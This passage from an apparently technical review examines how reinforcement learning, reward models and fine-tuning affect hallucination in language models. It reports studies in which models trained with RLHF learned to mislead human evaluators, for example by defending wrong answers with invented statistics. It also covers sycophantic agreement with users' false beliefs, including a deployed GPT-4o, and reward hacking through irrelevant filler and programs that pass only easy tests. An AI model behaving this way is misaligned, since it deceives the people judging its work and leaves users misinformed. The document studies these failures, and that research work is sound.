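| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct / R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 / 6.9 | 38.4 / 11.6 | 32.0 / 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct / R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 / 8.8 | 36.7 / 14.6 | 12.2 / 4.6 |
| GPT-4o / o1 | 59.0 / 62.4 | 62.6 / 70.2 | 53.1 / 56.0 |

The distilled models in the second and third rows learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so a reward applied to them cannot explain their low scores. Their HaluEval scores are also far below the 50% that random choice would give, which suggests that many responses failed for some other reason, such as being incomplete. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) likewise found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning generally reduced hallucination,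 while either distillation or reinforcement learning alone increased it.

Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval responses in which DeepSeek-R1 was wrong and DeepSeek-V3 was right. The most common cause was an error in the reasoning, and the second was correct reasoning with a final answer that didn't match it. In other cases, R1 reached the right answer but changed it after further reasoning. Li and Ng suggest that outcome rewards may cause these errors because they don't depend on the intermediate steps. But all 200 responses had wrong answers, which an outcome reward would penalize. These responses don't show that training had rewarded similar errors on other questions.

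Their theoretical account has three parts, all about the final answer:

- When right answers are rare, updates are noisy. If the chance of a right answer is p, the variance of the update relative to its squared mean is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.01.
- To find rare right answers, the policy has to keep trying varied outputs, and many of these will be false.
- A policy that always gives the same wrong answer earns 0 every time, so the reward never moves it away.

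The first and third points follow from the mathematics, but they describe how training can fail to correct an error, not how it creates one. The second is a condition for successful exploration that training need not satisfy. The rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues observed during GRPO suggests that their training did not satisfy it.

### Scoring each step

Li and Ng's method, FSPO, aims to give true and false sentences in the same rollout different advantages instead of a shared one. It compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The reward for the rollout is its score for the final answer plus the average sentence score. FSPO then reverses the sign of the advantage for contradicted sentences when the rollout's advantage is positive, and for supported sentences when it is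 negative. If a rollout has an advantage of +1.2, for example, the tokens of a contradicted sentence receive −1.2.

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Base improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA. It also improved on mathematics, from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500. The gains on HalluQA, which is in Chinese, suggest that the benefit extends beyond the kind of question used in training.

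Comparing a model before and after training mixes the effects of the new reward and the extra training. Li and Ng therefore also trained with ordinary GRPO on the same data, and with a version that added the sentence scores to the reward but did not reverse advantages. FSPO did better than both on HaluEval and MATH-500. This is good evidence that assigning credit by sentence helps, although they did not test whether it stops the model from memorizing falsehoods.

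Other work supports scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used a reward model that graded mathematical solutions against a rubric. Among solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, cases of jumping to the answer without a valid derivation fell from 175 to 50. Irrelevant steps rose from 67 to 118, which the paper attributes to more detailed reasoning.

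Checking the facts in a model's reasoning is harder than checking its final answer. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) points out that methods such as FSPO largely depend on external knowledge, which a developer may not have for every training question. Checking also takes more work as the number of sentences grows. A reward for supported sentences could lead a model to pad its reasoning with trivial facts, though Li and Ng report that FSPO's responses were about as long as GRPO's.

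Retractions pose a harder problem. Atmakuru and Goyal's results suggest penalizing a false statement even if the model later corrects it, but they warn that this could suppress the habit of proposing and rejecting ideas that makes long reasoning useful. A common step-level reward has the opposite fault. It grades a step by sampling several continuations and counting how many reach the right answer, so a wrong step can get a high grade because the model later corrects it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find such corrections and stops counting those continuations in the step's favour. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) cuts the reasoning off where a checker detects an unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from the faithful sentences before it, so that training can compare continuations with the same faithful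 beginning.

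## Reward models that cannot check the facts

A correctness-only reward needs an answer key, and a reward for true sentences needs passages to check them against. Developers have neither for much of what people ask a chatbot to do, such as giving advice or explaining a news story. For these prompts they usually rely on a reward model trained on the preferences of people who may not have known which response was true.

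### What a comparison teaches

For two responses to the same prompt x, the standard Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between their scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training adjusts the reward model r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

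loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, other response))

If the preferred response scores one point more than the other, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point less, the loss is 1.31.

Truth does not appear in either formula. Training can lower the loss by favoring any feature that is more common in preferred responses. Truth is one of those features when raters can verify a claim, but otherwise they have to judge by something else. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that people approve flawed responses that are assertive, sycophantic or verbose. They also cite a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which learned to write longer answers of lower quality. Length is especially easy to learn. *Scaling Laws for Reward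 Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

### Agreeing with a false belief

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe. When the belief is false, the endorsement is a hallucination, even if the model would have answered a neutral question correctly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) traced how a bias in the raters' choices can reach the trained policy.

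If the Bradley–Terry formula can represent the raters' preferences exactly, the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average when the average log-odds of preferring agreement over correction are positive. Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without meeting this condition. Suppose they prefer it with 60% probability in nine pairs out of ten, and with 1% probability in the tenth, where the endorsed belief is absurd. The log-odds are about +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth. They average about −0.09, so the reward model would score correction slightly higher on average.

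The second step is from reward model to policy. Under the objective with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the penalty's coefficient, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing responses always score one point more than corrections. The best policy then agrees 40% of the time with β = 1 and 93% of the time with β = 0.25. If the starting model never agreed, the best policy would never agree either, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

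Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's error. They took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a message in which the user challenged the model's first answer without grounds. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

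They then sampled N responses to each prompt from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. They had grouped the prompts using a different model's responses, so the grouping was a prediction about new responses. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts than its SFT counterpart. Optimizing the same reward model can therefore make a policy more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others.

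Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep agreement at the starting model's rate. In the example above, the penalty would be one point. They derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it. Applying it requires a detector that recognizes agreement with a false belief, and they warn that a policy optimized against such a detector may exploit its errors.

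It is less clear why raters would favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, because that person may hold the misconception in the prompt. Sycophancy has also appeared in a deployed product: the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that after an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet that they were "stepping into something very big".

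### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues compared what people approved with what was correct. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model two-choice questions from QuALITY, each on a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and had it choose an answer and argue for it. They trained the model with PPO, using either a general reward model trained on users' votes on the website Chatbot Arena or a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments.

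A second model wrote programs for the APPS benchmark. In a pilot study, evaluators had run an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding the model for any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 QuALITY evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten APPS evaluators, all students experienced in Python, had ten minutes and could run the program. Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

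| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that restates the result, gives the change in correctness as −1.8 for the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance when choosing between the two answers.

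After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics in quotation marks, as if from a source. The evaluator accepted the answer and wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward models for QuALITY received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the passage. The reward models could therefore reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. When the researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it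 classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer. When they reran the original setup, the trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the new model and prompt but shortened the texts again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passages. The change of model or prompt must also have had some effect, because the reward rose at the expense of accuracy in the original setup but not in the new run with shortened texts.

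The critique covers one of the three settings in detail and does not repeat the human study. Wen told Chandna and colleagues that withholding the passage was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids. Either way, the 2024 figures show what happened when a reward model could not check the answer, and they are weak evidence about RLHF with a reward model that can. Wen and colleagues' own control supports this reading, because when they trained on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the model's remaining errors misled people far less often.

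*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that approval rose while candour fell. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. Four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent on the Marketplace benchmark: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Only unverified claims come close to hallucination as defined here, and a test for false statements would not detect paltering.

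### Optimizing past the reward model's knowledge

As the policy changes during training, the reward model faces distribution shift because it has to score responses unlike those it learned from. Training also favors high-scoring responses, including those whose scores are too high.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects the goal that the reward is meant to represent. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against the smaller models and recorded the true reward throughout the optimization.

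They measured the distance from the starting model as d = √KL. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model, and the starting model's average reward is 0. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4 and natural logarithms, the curve gives:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
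| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The true reward peaks at a distance of about 4.5. Nearly all the improvement is gone by a distance of 12, and further training makes the policy worse than the starting model. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer watching only that score would see steady progress. For best-of-N sampling, the curve is R(d) = d(a − bd), which also rises and then falls.

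Even without any shift, high-scoring responses would tend to have lower true rewards than their scores suggest. If a score is the true reward plus independent random noise, selecting high scores also favors responses whose noise happens to be positive. When the noise varies as much as the true reward and both follow normal distributions, a response that scores 2 points above average has an expected true reward only 1 point above average. But under this model the expected true reward still increases with the score, so the observed decline needs another explanation. Reward-model shift is a natural candidate.

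Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the true reward available at a given distance from the starting model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result may depend on their settings.

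*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO and found that it described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' responses. Doing without a separate reward model therefore does not avoid overoptimization. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results for these methods do not favor the logarithmic form.

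Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In an idealized model where the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here s is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. With s = 1, p = 1 and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 9.9, so increasing K beyond 9.9 cannot raise the ceiling above 4.45. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.94.

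To test the predicted growth, they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation. Developers who collect more preferences can safely optimize a little more, but the benefit of additional preferences shrinks quickly.

In both the 2022 and 2026 experiments, the true reward was the score given by another, larger reward model. If that model favoured confident falsehoods, a policy could earn a higher true reward while hallucinating more. The curves show how optimizing against an imperfect copy of a standard eventually produces worse results by that standard, but they don't measure how often the policy makes false statements at any given distance.

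### Scores for unfamiliar responses

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measures a reward model's errors directly, while the overoptimization curves show the consequences of such errors. The researchers used a small reward model and English texts, each with two summaries and a record of which one people preferred. They translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred summary scored higher. Confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability that the model assigns to the summary it scored higher, and a lower expected calibration error (ECE) means that confidence matches accuracy more closely.

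| Text | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Changing the responses did more damage than changing the prompts, and it is the responses that policy drift changes.

To vary the distribution shift more finely, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with increasing probability. When they altered a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they altered most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. Good calibration on heavily shifted responses is weak evidence that the reward model can judge them, because a model that chooses at random with about 50% confidence is also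 well calibrated. A policy that changes gradually would first produce slightly shifted responses, for which high scores are least trustworthy.

Translated text and scrambled words do not closely resemble the output of a policy in training, and LeVine and colleagues note that people's original preferences may not apply to heavily scrambled text. The study also used only one reward model. A more recent comparison suggests that sensitivity to changed wording depends partly on how the reward model is trained. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trained reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT on one preference dataset and tested them on others, including reWordBench, which transforms the test inputs. Its method, CROME, outperformed a standard reward model and an earlier robust method, typically by several standard deviations. This is progress on handling reworded inputs, but it does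 not show that the improved models can recognize an unfamiliar falsehood.

In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues recommend watching for responses that earn an unusually high reward but do poorly under independent checks, and testing the trained policy with something other than the reward model that trained it. LeVine and colleagues tried a warning sign that takes less work, computed from the two scores alone. It separated translated summaries from English ones with an AUROC of only 0.73, so it would miss many unfamiliar responses or raise many false alarms. Kang and colleagues instead propose conservative reward models, which avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses.

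### Rewards that look things up

A developer can also give the scorer access to evidence. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a retrieval system finds documents similar to the response, and a checker compares the two. The reward is 1 if the response is consistent with the documents and 0 otherwise. This is meant to make any response with a factual error less likely while preserving correct answers and abstentions. An abstention contains no factual error, so the reward gives the policy little reason to answer, and the method relies on the KL penalty to keep the starting model's correct answers.

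*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) gives partial credit. It extracts the separate claims in a response, checks each against retrieved evidence and starts from the reward

S/(1 + T)

where T is the number of claims and S is the number that the evidence supports. Plain precision, S/T, would give full marks to a response with a single true claim. The added 1 in the denominator reduces that response's reward to 0.5. But a response with twenty claims, eight of them unsupported, now earns 12/21, or about 0.57. The formula weakens the incentive to say almost nothing by paying for volume, even at the cost of errors.

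The full reward therefore adds terms for the number of supported claims and for relevance as judged by a language model. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses a reward of this type as a baseline, states that such terms are meant to prevent overly short responses. In an ablation in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a judge preferred the model trained with the factuality term alone to the starting model only 43.5% of the time, and some of the facts the trained model stated had little to do with the question. With the relevance term added, the win rate was 54.4% and precision rose by 23.1 points. Putting heavy weight on detail produced 88% more factual claims than the starting model but lowered the win rate to 45.7%.

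Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others. None of the five reproduced in full. The FLAME method, which trains with DPO on responses ranked by precision, did improve factuality, but it won only 37.7% of comparisons for helpfulness, against a published 51.2%. Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the same prompts. These are the results for biographies of up to 1,024 tokens, with recall measured against a target of 20 supported claims:

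| | Claims per response | Supported claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.472 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.466 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.440 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.019 |

FAITH had the highest precision because it wrote almost nothing. Its training reward came from short questions with answer keys, not from retrieval, but its results show how a precision score can favour an uninformative model. On another set of prompts, its precision was 0.101 if responses without claims counted as zero and 0.781 if they were excluded. Using the second convention as a reward would encourage the policy to answer only when one safe claim would be enough.

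Supported claims can also be irrelevant. Such filler appeared in 36% of the biographies from FactGRPO, and its reward rose with the amount of filler. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. But 36% was at the low end for the methods that gave long answers, whose rates reached 46%. The reward clearly favors filler, but these figures do not show that training on it produced more filler.

The claim checker also makes the opposite error, rejecting true claims when it finds no support for them. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the checker was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A reward based on it would often penalize true statements, and a policy could respond by keeping to well-documented facts. The results also depend on the source of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the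 Wikipedia article on each person, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed.

In these comparisons, Amatya and colleagues trained once with each method and updated only a small set of added weights. When they tried to reproduce FactGRPO's original results, they used a tenth of the published training steps. They cannot rule out that full training would have worked better.

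On the short factual questions in SimpleQA, the model trained with FactGRPO, a method designed to make long answers more factual, gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the starting model. The starting model abstained on 81.2% of the questions and got 15.4% wrong, while the FactGRPO model abstained on 41.4% and got 53.4% wrong. The reward may not have caused this increase, because the method begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Across the five methods, the stage after SFT changed accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 points, and Amatya and colleagues believe that SFT had already set the format and length of the answers.

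## How fine-tuned models answer questions unlike their training data

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that when a fine-tuned model doesn't know an answer, it gives the kind of response it learned to give to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. A model trained to give definite answers to those questions will invent answers, while one trained to say "I don't know" will abstain.

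Kang and colleagues call a question "unfamiliar" if the pretrained model answers it badly even after seeing a few examples of the task. They drew their test and training questions from the same datasets, so their experiments vary how far a question lies from the model's pretrained knowledge while keeping the subject and format the same.

### One guess for everything unfamiliar

The proposal rests on what lowers the training loss. On a familiar question, the pretrained network already associates the question with its answer, and fine-tuning can build on that. On an unfamiliar one it has no such association, but it can still lower its loss by learning which responses do best on unfamiliar questions as a group. This blind guess is

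P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar training examples

where L is the loss and sᵢ is the supervision for example i, either a target response or a reward function. P_unf is the same whatever the question.

Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. In one SFT run on MMLU, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A to D. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions moved towards the mix of letters in its own unfamiliar training examples, whatever the right answer was.

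On TriviaQA, a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but on questions chosen without regard to familiarity, and its abstentions did not depend on familiarity. The difference therefore came from which training questions had the label.

The reinforcement-learning runs used PPO with two reward functions. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0. A random choice among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, models increasingly guessed at random when abstaining scored −3 and increasingly abstained when it scored 0. The first reward function is equivalent to rewarding only correctness,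 since it scores abstentions and wrong answers the same. Only the abstention score differed between the two, so this was an early controlled test of its effect.

Later work has largely confirmed the pattern. When Wei and colleagues changed only the score for abstaining, Llama switched from guessing to mostly abstaining on the hardest CRAG questions. But reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy samples, and the policy may never produce P_unf, even though it is the best guess. In the KARL experiments, rewarding abstention could not restore it after training had eliminated it. Abstention collapse complicates this further, because a model can apply its response to unfamiliar questions to ones it could have answered.

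### Reward models that underrate unfamiliar claims

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models trained to predict 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Half of the familiar training responses were correct. As test inputs became less familiar, the predicted reward approached 1 if all the unfamiliar training responses were correct and 0 if they were all incorrect. A reward model trained on true claims it cannot verify can therefore learn to give a high score to any claim it cannot verify.

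They argue that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. If the reward model scores a false claim too high, training encourages the policy to make such claims. If it scores an unfamiliar true claim too low, the policy only learns to leave it out. Their conservative reward model is designed to err on the low side. To build it, they fine-tune a pretrained model for the task, sample its responses, label them for accuracy, and train a reward model on the labels, starting from the same pretrained model. Where that model lacks knowledge, most of its claims are false, so most unfamiliar examples have low rewards.

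For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on responses from GPT-3.5, which could include true claims that Llama 2 did not know. An automated fact-checker scored the responses used to train both reward models, giving +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. They then used each reward model to train the same SFT model with PPO. The table gives the average share of true facts in the responses.

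| | SFT only | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two PPO models stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative reward model helped mainly by reducing the number of false ones. Counting true facts as well as false ones is useful, since *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training in which measured factual errors fell largely because outputs became shorter and made fewer claims.

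One prompt asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show. The SFT model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

Low labels for unfamiliar claims may not have caused the whole improvement. GPT-3.5's responses also differ in style from the policy's, so the standard reward model was subject to more reward-model shift. Training the other reward model on text closer to the policy's own would probably have helped even without the low labels.

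### New facts can cause errors without a reward

SFT can increase hallucination on its own, which matters because developers often run it before reward-based training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions with correct answers. Before training, they sampled the model's answers to each question under ten prompts and classed the question as Unknown if none were correct. They then varied the share of Unknown questions in the training data.

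The model learned the Unknown answers slowly. If training stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, these answers did little harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all and did worse on other questions. When the model was trained only on Unknown questions, its accuracy on facts that the original model had reliably recalled was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end.

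A linear formula summarized the effect on test accuracy, in percentage points:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Gekhman and colleagues also tested the model on seven types of fact absent from the training data. For these, the formula was 36.2 + 3.2 × K − 3.0 × U. If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points on the trained types of fact and 1.5 points on the new ones. Learning the locations of obscure places could therefore make the model slightly worse at naming a company's founder.

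Replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of the wrong answers. When the dataset had equal numbers of known and Unknown questions, a model fully trained on the true answers answered every question and got 61.2% wrong. With the replacement labels, it answered 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell to about 21% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 38.8% to about 34%. SFT alone can therefore change abstention about as much as the three-outcome rewards did.

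In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without unknown facts in the training data, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8%.

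Their remedy, self-distillation, freezes a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts. Training then continues on both kinds of fact, with a KL term that penalizes departures from the frozen copy's output probabilities. With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses, self-distillation reduced the fall from 7.4 points to 1.7.

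### Learned guessing or damaged memory?

Gekhman and colleagues take the harm on new types of fact as support for a behavioural explanation, in which training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer without relevant knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues favour interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things. To compare the explanations, they invented places and taught models which country each was in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

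With a million invented places, realistic names lowered accuracy on held-out known facts by 39 points. Identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale. With 10,000 places, the researchers also replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of an identifier. The more closely the model's internal representations of the invented places resembled those of real cities, the more it forgot:

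| Type of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a memory that links each subject's representation to an answer. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of "Greece" for every subject, in proportion to how much its representation overlaps with Bergadena's. The overlap with Milan is large, so the model may start to place Milan in Greece. Interference from M new facts grows with M times the average squared overlap. Realistic names overlap more with known names than identifiers do, so they should cause more forgetting for the same number of new facts, as they did. The explanation predicts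 this order but not how far accuracy falls in each case.

The identifiers are strong evidence against a habit of guessing that spreads equally to all questions, but a model could still have a habit that spreads mainly to similar ones. For example, it might learn to guess when it sees an odd string beginning with "Loc_" and still answer questions about Milan as before. Such a habit would also spread further as the invented names became more realistic.

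Kaplan and colleagues count wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, while Kang and colleagues look at how a model responds to questions it could never answer. So interference could explain the loss of known facts even if a learned guess explains the answers to unfamiliar questions.

Correctness-only GRPO should largely avoid the damage from teaching a model facts it doesn't know. It trains on the model's own rollouts, and if none of them is right, the reward produces no update. But Atmakuru and Goyal found that rewarded rollouts can still reinforce falsehoods the model wrote.

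### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much SFT and reinforcement learning disturb a model's existing abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The reinforcement-learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, without a KL penalty. The SFT runs used the same prompts with example responses, which came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at the same level of success on the new task.

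As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their performance on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models did similarly well on the new task only by losing some of their earlier abilities, and they lost the most when trained on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, which means training on responses sampled from the current policy. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 40% of the time, by another method 10% of the time, and fails the other 50%. Scaling up both successful methods in proportion, to 80% and 20%, gives a KL divergence from the starting model of log(1/0.5), or about 0.69, measured as in the KL penalty. SFT on examples that all use the rarer method would move the model towards using it every time, for a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both models would solve the problem every time, but SFT would have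 moved the model much further from where it started.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest divergence from the starting model. Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. Training only on the model's own correct responses, without pushing down the wrong ones, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used negative examples from another model behaved like SFT. In a toy task with handwritten digits, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. These results suggest that the source of the training responses protects earlier abilities, and that an SFT dataset can provide the same protection.

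Divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well, with a quadratic curve explaining 96% of the variation in the toy task and 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with GRPO than with SFT, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. In some cases a larger divergence came with less forgetting.

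A divergence measured on the new task can also miss changes on other tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that uses the divergence on the earlier task's outputs. The usual KL penalty in GRPO covers only the current training prompts, so it does not provide this guarantee.

### Does less drift mean fewer hallucinations?

Shenfeld and colleagues focused on retained ability, not hallucination. Of their six benchmarks, only TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The others cover abilities such as following instructions and writing code. We can reasonably infer that a model that keeps its factual knowledge will make fewer errors than one that loses it, but not that it will be better at declining to answer when it doesn't know.

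A large loss of abstention can require little drift. In the hallucination-tax experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable questions before training and 8% afterwards. If only the choice between answering and declining had changed, the divergence on those questions would be

0.08 × log(0.08/0.30) + 0.92 × log(0.92/0.70) ≈ 0.15

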